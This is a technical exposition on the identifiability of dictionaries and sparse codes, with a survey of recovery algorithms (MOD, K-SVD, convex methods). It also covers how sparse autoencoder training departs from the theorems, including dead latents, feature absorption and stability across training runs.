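Here D has K atoms of unit length, the data vector x has d entries, and the code z has K entries, at most s of them nonzero. The task is to find D and the codes from many such data vectors. Without the sparsity limit, we could stretch and rotate the atoms freely, like the factors of a low-rank matrix. But doing so would usually give the codes many more nonzero entries, so sparsity can remove this ambiguity, much as non-Gaussian sources do in ICA.

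### Codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know D. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions (K > d), so x = Dz has infinitely many solutions. Whether only one of them is sparse depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, no vector has two different codes with at most s nonzero entries each.

Suppose that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2s nonzero entries. If z and z′ differed, this would be a linear dependence among at most 2s atoms, which contradicts the assumption about the spark. Conversely, if 2s or fewer atoms are dependent, moving half of the dependence's terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two codes.

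Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. No two of them are parallel, but three vectors in a plane are always dependent, so the spark is 3. One-atom codes are therefore unique, but two-atom codes are not. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also √2 times the third. We could prefer the shorter code, although the data may have come from the longer one. That preference doesn't help with (2, 1), which equals twice the first atom plus the second, and also the first atom plus √2 times the third.

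A dictionary with atoms in random directions almost surely has a spark of d + 1, the largest possible value for an overcomplete dictionary. However, computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard. Even when the spark is high, some atoms can be so close to linearly dependent that a little noise makes different codes indistinguishable.

Mutual coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine μ between two different atoms, and if μ(2s − 1) < 1, the spark exceeds 2s. To see why, suppose that a combination c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … of at most 2s atoms is zero, and let c₁ be its largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with a₁ gives

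|c₁| ≤ μ(|c₂| + |c₃| + …) ≤ μ(2s − 1)|c₁|,

which is impossible if μ(2s − 1) < 1. For the three atoms in the plane, μ is 0.71, so the test certifies codes with one atom but not with two. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the condition as μ(s − 1) < 1. That is too weak, since it would also certify codes with two of these three atoms.

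The coherence test is conservative. Any 10,000 atoms in 5,000 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.01, so the test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 50 active atoms. The spark of a random dictionary of this size guarantees it for up to 2,500.

Restricted isometry, which also appeared in the results on low-rank matrices, is less pessimistic than coherence and, unlike the spark, takes account of noise. For a dictionary, it means that

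(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2s nonzero entries. If δ < 1, no nonzero code of this kind gives the zero vector, so the spark exceeds 2s. In addition, two s-sparse codes at distance 1 from each other always give data vectors at least √(1 − δ) apart. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, explain that random dictionaries are very likely to be good enough for sparse recovery once

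d ≥ C s log(K/s)

for some constant C. The number of active atoms can then be almost proportional to the dimension.

A unique code can still be hard to find. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 atoms out of 10,000, far too many to try. The usual solution is to minimize the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which is a convex problem. For the vector (1, 1) above, this sum is 2 for the code with two atoms and 1.41 for the code with one, so the method picks the sparser code. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits Donoho, Candès and Tao with working out in the early 2000s when solving this convex problem gives the sparsest code.

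### When the data determine the dictionary

If D is also unknown, we can recover it at best up to the order, signs and scale of its atoms. Whether we can do so depends on the data as well as on D.

With one active atom per vector, the data lie on K lines through the origin, and one vector from each line is enough to identify the dictionary. Any dictionary with K atoms that represents these vectors using one atom each must have an atom on every line. The same atom can't lie on two of the lines, because two true atoms would then be parallel, so the dictionary's K atoms are the true ones.

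With two active atoms, every data vector lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in a line along atom 1, so we can find the atom's direction once we have identified both planes. Any two vectors lie in a common plane, so the first sign that vectors share their atoms is a third vector in the same plane.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this idea into a theorem. It requires that the dictionary have a spark above 2s, that the data include at least s + 1 vectors for every combination of s atoms, and that vectors from different combinations not fall into a common s-dimensional subspace by accident. For 100 atoms, the second condition requires 14,850 vectors when two atoms are active at a time and about 452 million when five are. The theorem applies the same conditions to any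 rival dictionary and its codes, so it doesn't exclude rivals that violate them.

Hillar and Sommer removed every condition on the rival dictionary except those on its size and the sparsity of its codes. They constructed s·C(K, s)² codes that determine every dictionary with a spark above 2s, where C(K, s) is the number of combinations of s atoms. Each combination of true atoms occurs in s·C(K, s) vectors, but the rival has only C(K, s) combinations, so by the pigeonhole principle at least s of those vectors must share a combination in the rival as well. These s vectors span the same subspace as the true atoms that produce them, so the rival's atoms span it too. Once all the subspaces match, the atoms must also match, because the intersections of the subspaces determine them. For 100 atoms with two active, this construction needs 49 million vectors. If the codes are random, s + 1 vectors per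 combination are again enough, with probability one.

Real data contain noise and never include all combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the noise if the noise is small enough. They also showed that far fewer combinations are enough, provided that each atom is the only one common to all the combinations in which it occurs and that every atom occurs in equally many combinations. For example, we could arrange 100 atoms in a 10 × 10 grid and use only the 10 rows and 10 columns as combinations. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and its column. The theorem still requires an enormous number of vectors from each combination, although small simulations suggest that a small fraction of them is usually enough.

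The theorem also allows the learned dictionary to be larger than the true one, but the guarantee is then weaker. If every atom occurs in r combinations, each surplus atom lowers the number of true atoms guaranteed to be recovered by r − 1. In the grid, r is 2, so a learned dictionary of 110 atoms must contain at least 90 of the 100 true ones. If we instead arrange the atoms in a ring and use every run of 10 neighbors, r is 10 and the guarantee covers only 10 atoms. Whenever two or more atoms are active at a time, the guarantee disappears once the learned dictionary is twice as large as the true one.

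Uniqueness depends on the data as well as the spark. If two atoms always occur together, any two directions in their plane fit the data as well as the true ones, whatever the spark. People sometimes forget the conditions on the data. Wang and colleagues' recovery theorem, for instance, assumes a spark above 2s but doesn't require the atoms to occur in varied combinations.

Uniqueness also does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the dictionary. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues trained a standard sparse autoencoder on 100,000 vectors, each made from five of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. The spark of such a dictionary is almost surely 81, far above the 11 that uniqueness requires. Under the best matching of learned to true atoms, the cosine between them averaged only 0.479. A variant that puts its latents in a fixed order reached 0.814 and reconstructed the data more accurately,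 so the standard autoencoder had not found the best solution.

### Two alternating algorithms

The classical algorithms try to minimize the squared error ‖X − DZ‖², where the columns of X are the data vectors and the columns of Z are their codes. The method of optimal directions (MOD) repeats three steps:

1. Hold D fixed and find a sparse code for each data vector. A simple way is thresholding, which selects the s atoms with the largest absolute inner products with the vector and fits their coefficients by least squares.
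2. Hold the codes fixed and refit all the atoms at once by least squares, D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.
3. Rescale every atom to length one.

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein also introduced in 2006, differs in the second step by updating one atom at a time. It takes the data vectors whose codes use that atom, subtracts the contributions of all other atoms, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainder (the leading singular vector). It updates the atom's coefficients at the same time but does not change the zeros in the codes.

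Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular directions in the plane, one is active at a time, and the guess is the true dictionary rotated by less than 45 degrees. Thresholding then assigns every data vector to the correct atom, and one refit gives the true dictionary exactly. With more active atoms, the update still works if thresholding selects the right ones. Each refitted atom is then roughly a weighted average of the data vectors that contain it. These vectors also contain other atoms, but the contributions of those atoms cancel if their coefficients are positive as often as negative.

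Now suppose there are three perpendicular atoms, again with one active at a time and all equally common. One guessed atom is correct, another is a slightly tilted copy of it, and the third lies halfway between the two remaining true atoms. The tilted copy never activates, because the correct guess always fits better. The third guess has to represent both of those atoms, and every MOD update returns the same halfway direction. Gaussian mixtures have similar bad solutions, with one center stuck between two groups.

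Like other alternating methods, dictionary learning algorithms such as K-SVD are guaranteed at best to reach a point that neither step can improve. In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of K-SVD's objective. Such a result gives a reason to expect K-SVD to stay near the true dictionary once it gets there, but doesn't show how close it has to start.

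### How close the start has to be

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, measured a basin of attraction for a version of MOD. It finds codes by minimizing the sum of absolute values and sets small coefficients to zero. The dictionary must have a restricted isometry constant below 0.1, all combinations of s atoms must be equally likely, and the number of samples must be of order K². If every atom in the starting guess is within

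1/(2592s²)

of a true one, up to sign, the bound on the error at least halves in each round.

For five active atoms, this distance is 0.000015. The theorem also requires s to be at most of order d^(1/6), so ten active atoms need at least a million dimensions even if we ignore the constants. With the constants, even one active atom needs more than two billion dimensions. These constants come from the proof and are a poor guide to how the algorithm behaves in practice, but they mean that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover realistic runs.

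Nine years later, Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved convergence from a larger basin, of order 1/log K, for MOD and a close relative of K-SVD, both with thresholding. The allowed starting distance now hardly depends on the number of active atoms. For 10,000 equally common atoms with 10 active at a time and coefficients of equal size, it is about 0.0006 with the constants in the new theorem, compared with 0.000004 in the earlier one. According to Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, Arora and colleagues had already reached order 1/log in 2015 with an algorithm that updates the dictionary by gradient steps.

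Ruetz and Schnass also allow much more distant starts if each guessed atom's inner product with one true atom exceeds its inner products with all the others by a factor of order log K. The guessed atoms must also have low coherence among themselves. A random start is unlikely to qualify, because a random direction has similar small inner products with many atoms. Some such requirement is probably unavoidable for overcomplete dictionaries, since both algorithms converge to the wrong dictionary from some low-coherence starts.

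Their theorem is the first of its kind to let some atoms occur much more often than others, as they do in images. Even with unlimited noiseless data, there may be a limit to how close the algorithm can come to the true dictionary, because a few combinations of atoms may be so close to linearly dependent that thresholding gets their codes wrong. The stricter condition 2sμ < 1 removes this limit for a sparse coding method that selects atoms one by one.

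In *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, a paper at a major conference, Chatterji and Bartlett (2017) claimed that their algorithm converges from random starts. The proof was wrong, and in an erratum they withdrew the claim and added the assumption that every entry of the initial dictionary is within 1/(4000M²s) of the true entry, where M is an upper bound on the size of the code's coefficients. Even a dictionary of zeros is too far away, because the theorem assumes that each true atom has an entry larger than 1/(4000M²s). The corrected theorem is a local result for up to order √d active atoms, with an error bound that shrinks by an eighth in each step.

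Another algorithm can supply the good starting point. Two data vectors that share an atom tend to be more correlated than two that don't, so the algorithm can cluster the data by shared atoms and estimate each atom from its cluster. Agarwal and colleagues combine such a method with their alternating algorithm and obtain exact recovery without a prior guess. This combination requires even sparser codes, with s at most of order d^(1/9). A clustering method by Arora and colleagues relaxes the limit to the smaller of K^(1/6) and √d, up to constants.

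### Complete dictionaries

A complete dictionary D has as many atoms as dimensions, and its atoms are linearly independent. D is therefore invertible, so Z = D⁻¹X, and each row of Z is a weighted sum of the rows of X. The rows of Z are sparse because each atom is inactive in most data vectors. We can therefore look for sparse combinations of the rows of X without knowing D.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, recovered the dictionary by solving a series of linear programs. Each one minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵀX over the weights w, under a constraint that excludes w = 0. A linear program has no bad local optima, so the starting point doesn't matter. They also proved that order d log d random samples determine the codes.

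The method needs very sparse codes and fails once the number of active atoms exceeds order √(d log d), which for d = 1,000 is about 80 if we ignore the constant. The original proof also required order d² log² d samples, or about 48 million for d = 1,000. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) shows that a modified version succeeds with order d log d samples, or about 7,000.

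Sun, Qu and Wright went further in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015), where up to almost half of the code's entries may be nonzero. For perpendicular atoms, they look for a unit vector q that makes the average of |qᵀx| small, using a smooth approximation to the absolute value. In two dimensions, with one atom active at a time and coefficients of ±1, this average is

(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)/2,

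where θ is the angle between q and the first atom. It is 0.5 when q points along either atom, in either direction, and 0.71 halfway between them. The only minima are the two atoms and their opposites. The theorem says the same about d dimensions: with enough samples, there are exactly 2d local minima, one near each atom and one near its opposite. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015) proves this by covering the sphere with 2d symmetric regions and showing that each contains only one minimum. If the atoms aren't perpendicular, one can first transform the data to make them nearly so. The main cost is data, since the number of samples in the theorem grows at least as fast as d^5.5.

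Neither method works for overcomplete dictionaries. Both look for a direction q perpendicular to all atoms except one, so that qᵀx depends on a single entry of the code. With more atoms than dimensions, there is usually no such direction. In the three-atom example, the only direction perpendicular to (1, 0) is (0, 1), and with that choice qᵀx depends on the code entries of both remaining atoms.

Even when the dictionary is complete, plain alternation doesn't work from every starting point. Liang and colleagues proved that it recovers perpendicular atoms even if a constant fraction of each code (up to 1/144) is nonzero, and that the error at least halves in each round. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it requires a start whose total distance from the true dictionary is at most of order 1/log d. This distance combines the errors of all atoms, so with 1,000 atoms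 the typical error per atom must be about 30 times smaller.

Newer work also covers conditions that don't depend on random codes. *BLISS* (2026) describes geometric conditions on the codes under which minimizing a volume identifies a complete dictionary. This result concerns the uniqueness of the minimum, so an algorithm is still needed to find it.

### A proof for random starts

*Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, September 2026) still describes the guarantees for MOD and K-SVD as local. In its experiments, standard MOD usually failed from random starts. The paper proposes a simpler algorithm that looks for one atom at a time. It starts from a random direction, selects the 1/K of the data vectors that have the largest inner products with it, averages them, rescales the average to length one, and repeats.

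The proof assumes perpendicular atoms, codes whose nonzero entries all equal 1, and a data set that contains every combination of s atoms exactly once. Suppose the current direction has a larger inner product with atom 1 than with atom 2. If a selected vector contains atom 2 but not atom 1, exchanging the two gives another vector in the data set with an even larger inner product with the current direction, so the algorithm selects it too. The selection therefore contains atom 1 at least as often as atom 2, and the order of the atoms by inner product never changes.

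The leading atom's advantage also grows. After the first round, a vector without this atom can be selected only if it contains at least two of the few runners-up, and such vectors are rare. If K is large, then with high probability every selected vector contains the leading atom from the third round on. Each run finds a random atom, so finding them all takes about K log K runs, as in the coupon collector's problem. For 500 atoms that is 3,107 runs, and in a test with only 1% of all combinations the algorithm found the last atom on run 3,235.

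Methods with guarantees for perpendicular atoms already existed, so the main advance is the simplicity of the algorithm and the proof. In experiments beyond the theorem's scope, the algorithm found all 300 random atoms even when the dimension was only 30.

Another experiment suggests that alternating methods may do better if they don't solve each half of the problem completely. For 500 perpendicular atoms with five active at a time, MOD failed when it ran the coding algorithm to convergence before each dictionary update. When it took only a single coding step before each update, it missed just 5% to 15% of the atoms. Combining five such runs and keeping the atoms they had in common recovered all 500. Christie and colleagues suggest that the single step amplifies a slight initial preference for one atom, as in their proof, but they haven't proved this for MOD.

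### Assumptions to check in neural activations

As Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so we can't measure how far a learned dictionary is from the true one. But we can ask how plausible each assumption is for a given layer:

1. The activations are sums of fixed directions, with only a small remainder. Garfinkle and Hillar's error bound grows with the remainder and doesn't apply at all if it is too large.
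2. Few atoms are active at once. The limit is roughly d/log K for the most generous theorems about overcomplete dictionaries, and √d or less for many others.
3. No small group of atoms is close to dependent. We can compute the coherence of the learned dictionary, but the true atoms may overlap more.
4. Every atom occurs in varied company. Suppose that a network has one atom for "code" and another for "Python", which is never active without the first. We can then replace the Python atom with the sum of the two. If both are always equally active in Python text, the new dictionary even gives sparser codes than the true one.
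5. Coefficients are as often positive as negative. Ruetz and Schnass, Liang and colleagues, and Chatterji and Bartlett all assume this, whereas the codes of a typical sparse autoencoder are never negative.
6. No atom is too rare for the sample. In Ruetz and Schnass's theorem, the number of vectors per round grows with the inverse cube of the rarest atom's frequency, which for one in a million means at least 10¹⁸. They expect that the power 1.5 would be enough, or about 10⁹.
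7. The number of atoms is about right. A surplus weakens the uniqueness guarantee, and researchers who train sparse autoencoders choose the number of latents without knowing the number of features.
8. The algorithm starts in the right basin or doesn't need to. For overcomplete dictionaries, a random start followed by plain alternation has no such guarantee.

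## Sparse autoencoders: how training departs from the theorems

The algorithms in the last section search for each data vector's code. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the code of an activation h in one pass, as z = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are the encoder's weights and offsets and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The plain version described at the start, called the L1 version, is trained to minimize the squared error plus the penalty λ‖z‖₁. The TopK version keeps only the k largest entries of Wh + b and is trained to minimize the squared error alone. This lets the designer set the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting λ to reach the desired number.

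TopK also avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Suppose h consists of one atom with coefficient a, and only the right latent is active, with value z. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true coefficient of 1 is estimated as 0.9. Shi and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained even when their atoms are right.

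### One step instead of a search

When atoms overlap, one step is often not enough to find the best code. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed autoencoders whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Each latent's value is the inner product of the activation with the latent's own atom, or zero if that is negative. One of their examples has three true directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, giving the activation (0.17, 0.3). An autoencoder that has learned all three directions exactly computes the code (0.3, 0, 0), which reconstructs the activation as (0, 0.3). A search for the best code would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly. Neither is the true code, which no method could find from this activation, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount to every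 coefficient leaves the activation unchanged.

The code can be wrong even when the reconstruction is perfect. In another of their examples, the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The contributions of the last two mostly cancel, and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation exactly, but it gives the second feature, which was the strongest, a smaller coefficient than the first, which was the weakest.

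These problems disappear when features hardly ever occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that as the features become extremely sparse, the true directions minimize the reconstruction error and the codes become exact. They prove that this solution is unique if there are as many latents as features, but not if there are more, which is what designers usually aim for. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem covers at most 1,536 features for activations with 768 entries.

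MOD and K-SVD hold one half of the problem fixed while they improve the other, whereas people train a sparse autoencoder by taking many small gradient steps on the encoder and decoder together. The classical theorems about basins of attraction don't cover this approach. Joint training may not be a disadvantage, though, since MOD did better in Christie and colleagues' experiments when it took only one coding step before each update. Researchers also have to guess the right level of sparsity and number of latents.

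### Zero loss without a true feature

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the loss surface of sparse autoencoders and several related methods. They assume that every activation is a sum of n fixed directions w₁, …, wₙ with nonnegative coefficients, and that each feature is active with some small probability q. If q is small enough, nearly every input that contains a feature contains only one. They therefore replace the average squared error with

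Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖wᵢ − Dσ(Wwᵢ)‖²,

where σ is ReLU, TopK or a similar function, and Mᵢ depends on how often feature i occurs alone and how strong it then is. The two losses differ by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input.

This bound is informative only when features are very sparse. If inputs contain one feature on average (q = 1/n), the bound equals C, which the average error can't exceed anyway. For the bound to fall to 1% of C, only about one input in ten can contain any features.

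The approximate loss is biconvex as long as the activation pattern (which features activate which latents) stays the same, like the problems that alternating minimization usually handles. Within a pattern, the value of each active latent is linear in W, so the reconstructed vector is linear in W for fixed D and linear in D for fixed W. Once a change in W switches a latent on or off for some feature, the loss follows a different formula.

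The approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder rebuilds every feature direction exactly, and it can do this even if no latent matches a feature. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents have the atoms (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with encoder weights equal to their atoms. For the first feature, the first two latents have the value 0.71, and the rebuilt vector is

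0.71 · (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 · (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0).

The first and third latents rebuild the second feature in the same way, and the autoencoder also rebuilds every nonnegative mixture of the two features exactly. Its latents represent the sum of the features and their difference in each direction, much like the psychologists' general ability and leaning.

A sparsity constraint can exclude this solution. The L1 penalty for a single feature would be 1.41λ instead of λ. Top-1 would switch off one of the two latents the reconstruction needs, but Top-2 allows the solution. Tang and colleagues leave the L1 penalty out of their analysis, so their conclusion that the solution isn't unique doesn't automatically extend to the L1 version.

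### Two features and a dead latent

Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features, two latents and Top-1. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), and the second has only zeros. Both features then activate the first latent with value 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs each as (½, ½). The squared error is ½ per feature, so the loss is 1 if both features have weight 1. Giving each feature its own latent would reduce the loss to zero. The second latent is called a dead latent because it never activates.

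This solution is a partial optimum, since neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve it alone. With the encoder fixed, the first latent already has the best atom, which is the average of the two features. With the decoder fixed, activating the second latent would change nothing because its atom is zero.

Joint training can escape some partial optima, but whether it can escape this one depends on the activation function. With plain ReLU instead of Top-1, we can set both the second latent's encoder weights and its atom to (0.1, −0.1). The second latent then activates weakly for the first feature, the autoencoder rebuilds that feature as (0.51, 0.49), and the loss falls to 0.98. With Top-1, the same change has no effect, because the encoder keeps only the largest value, and the first latent's 1 exceeds the second's 0.1. As long as only the first latent is active, both reconstructions lie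 on a single line, and the loss can't fall below 1. No small step lowers the loss, so under Top-1 this partial optimum is also a spurious local optimum.

Partial optima with positive loss are common. If each feature activates exactly one latent, ten linearly independent features can be divided among latents in 115,975 ways, and only one of these gives every feature its own latent. For plain ReLU, a theorem of Tang and colleagues implies that each of the other 115,974 divisions has a partial optimum with positive loss. They show that the gradient is zero at these points, but not how often training ends there.

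One remedy is resampling, which resets dead latents to point towards activations that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. This large step can move training out of a solution like the one above. Tang and colleagues tried it on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. Resampling after 5,000 of the 30,000 training steps gave a lower final loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the revived latents matched real features.

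### Recovery on synthetic data

Tang and colleagues generated activations from 1,000 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about ten features active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents on them. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine above 0.95 with its direction. The TopK autoencoder recovered 84.9% of the features. The plain ReLU autoencoder recovered none, and its best match for each feature had an average cosine of only 0.205, compared with the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would give.

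They then tested anchoring, a method that requires knowing some of the true directions in advance. It adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the encoder weights and atoms of a few latents towards these directions. With 100 true directions as anchors, TopK's recovery of the remaining 900 rose to 87.6%. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch rather than per input, improved from 84.8% to 89.4%, while plain ReLU still recovered nothing.

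Another table in the paper gives a very different result for plain ReLU. At what appears to be nearly the same setting, it lists 85.5% recovery with anchoring and an average best match of 0.292. The two numbers can't both be right at a threshold of 0.95, because 85.5% of features above it would alone bring the average to at least 0.81.

Tang and colleagues also used anchoring on image embeddings from the model CLIP. The true features of these embeddings are unknown, so they substituted the average embedding of each image class. Anchoring 30 latents to these averages raised recovery from 0 to 24%. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test because the averages contain whatever all images have in common, and a latent anchored to one class may resemble the other classes for that reason alone.

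Anchors narrow down the answer by adding information that isn't in the activations, as the auxiliary variable does in nonlinear ICA. For a language model, someone would have to supply the correct directions, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge may not be available.

### Feature absorption

Better optimization may not recover the true features, because they may not minimize the loss. In the earlier example of atoms for "code" and "Python", replacing the Python atom with the sum of the two gave sparser codes. It also lowers the L1 penalty on Python text, from 2λ to 1.41λ if the two atoms are perpendicular and both have coefficient 1. But the "code" latent then no longer activates on Python text, so anyone using it to detect code would miss all of that text.

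Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption in 2024. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" if that word has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss when the narrow feature (the word "short") occurs only when the broad one (starting with S) does.

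Dorrell derives a more general condition on pairs of atoms, which implies that an optimal dictionary never contains such a nested pair. A small change to the dictionary shows why. Let p and c be the coefficients of the broad and the narrow feature, and tilt the narrow atom slightly towards the broad one, from w_c to w_c + εw_p. The reconstruction stays the same if we also lower the broad coefficient from p to p − εc, which saves λεc in penalty. The tilted atom is longer than 1 by about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two atoms, and shrinking it back to length one raises its coefficient by εc cos θ. In total the penalty falls by

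λεc(1 − cos θ),

which is positive unless the two atoms coincide. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. For two independent features this change is impossible, because some inputs contain only the narrow feature, and p − εc would then be negative.

Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about absorption, but it shows only that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern. Their approximate loss considers features one at a time, whereas absorption involves features that occur together. Dorrell's argument suggests that absorption results from successful training rather than from training getting stuck.

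Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared on text unlike the training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words is active so widely that it is active wherever a certain grammatical latent is. So a network may have nested concepts even if its autoencoder has no nested latents. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derives it for ideal codes, which a one-step encoder may not reach.

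### The wrong number of latents and the wrong sparsity

The argument about Python text applies to any input that activates two latents. Replacing both with a single atom along their sum lowers the L1 penalty if a spare latent is available. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own atom. These latents are degenerate, like the bird subspecies with one member. Adding another latent stops being useful only once the remaining error on every activation has length at most λ/2.

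Real autoencoders are far too small to reach this limit, but researchers see the same tendency when they train larger ones. A latent for mathematics in a small autoencoder may split into latents for geometry and topology in a larger one. The L1 loss can therefore keep falling after every feature has a latent, so it doesn't indicate the true number of features.

Choosing the wrong sparsity also changes which features training finds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that an autoencoder mixes correlated features when it has too few active latents and can settle on degenerate mixtures when it has too many.

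In the two-feature example, suppose that 80% of inputs are (1, 1), 10% are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1), but the designer chooses Top-1. With the true atoms, the autoencoder can rebuild only one of the two features in (1, 1), so the average squared error is 0.8. With the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), only the inputs (0, 1) have any error, ½ each, so the average is 0.05. Training for a lower error therefore leads away from the true features. With Top-2, the true dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, but if we also add a third latent, so does the false dictionary made of the features' sum and their two differences.

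Tang and colleagues found a similar effect when k is too large. With about ten features active at a time, TopK recovered all the features at k = 32, 93.9% at k = 64 and 86.7% at k = 128. They also varied how often features occur, and recovery was worse for sparser features, at 82% when each was active on 0.5% of inputs and 99% when each was active on 10%. (The paper labels these percentages as levels of sparsity, but the results for 1% match those of the main experiment, in which features are inactive 99% of the time.) This seems to contradict a theory in which extreme sparsity helps. If k stayed the same throughout, a likely explanation is that it was far too large for the sparse data and about right for the dense data.

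### Stable atoms and unstable codes

Because the true features of a real network are unknown, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability by comparing training runs. An autoencoder is nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms, and nearly the same code for almost every input, after we reorder the latents and flip signs where necessary. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the true features, but both could be wrong even if they agree.

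Two runs could learn the same atoms and still use different latents for the same vector. With the three atoms in a plane from the last section, for example, the vector (2, 1) had two equally sparse codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for any number of active latents from two upwards, there is a dictionary that allows this. Their theorem doesn't show that autoencoders tend to learn such a dictionary, and the one in the proof is rather contrived, since all its atoms lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents.

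A restricted isometry would exclude such dictionaries, but nobody can check it for every combination of thousands of atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets of atoms that are active in one or the other of two actual inputs, which we can estimate from samples. They call this an approximate restricted isometry. Their second theorem states that two runs agree on both atoms and codes, up to a small error, if four further conditions hold:

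1. Both autoencoders rebuild every input with an error of at most ε.
2. Each atom is the only one shared by some pair of inputs, and any two atoms also occur in separate inputs that share no atoms.
3. The codes for each combination of active latents vary in all directions.
4. The coefficients are the best possible ones for the latents that are active.

The permitted error is very small. In the best case, where the relevant atoms are exactly perpendicular, the theorem requires

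ε ≤ ζ/(24√k),

where ζ measures how much the codes vary, and is at most about 1 if the activations have length one. For k = 40 this means an error of at most 0.007, and at that limit the theorem guarantees only that matching atoms are within a distance of 0.5. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had mean squared errors of about 0.15 or more, so a typical error was about 0.4, more than fifty times too large.

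Nelson and colleagues also found a gap in their published proof while formalizing it in the proof checker Lean with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their condition on the variety of the codes was too weak, because the proof needs varied codes that share one set of active latents in the first autoencoder and one set in the second. They repaired the proof by assuming that the codes for each combination of active latents fill some region of space with positive density.

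In their experiments, they made three changes to the TopK autoencoder. AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones, so a direction that matters in both senses no longer needs two opposite atoms. A regularizer then pushes the dictionary towards the approximate restricted isometry. The last change replaces the one-step encoder with five rounds of

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(h − b)),

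starting from z = 0, where S is another learned matrix that can correct for overlaps between atoms.

They tested these changes on synthetic data made from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All autoencoders had 4,096 latents. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one, after matching.

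| Autoencoder | Synthetic: squared error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with regularizer | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| The same with multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, two runs with the multistep encoder agree almost perfectly. The earlier variants failed largely because of their encoders. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries AbsTopK had learned but found the codes with a conventional search algorithm, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The comparison is unfair to plain TopK because half the synthetic coefficients are negative, and TopK would need 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every atom.

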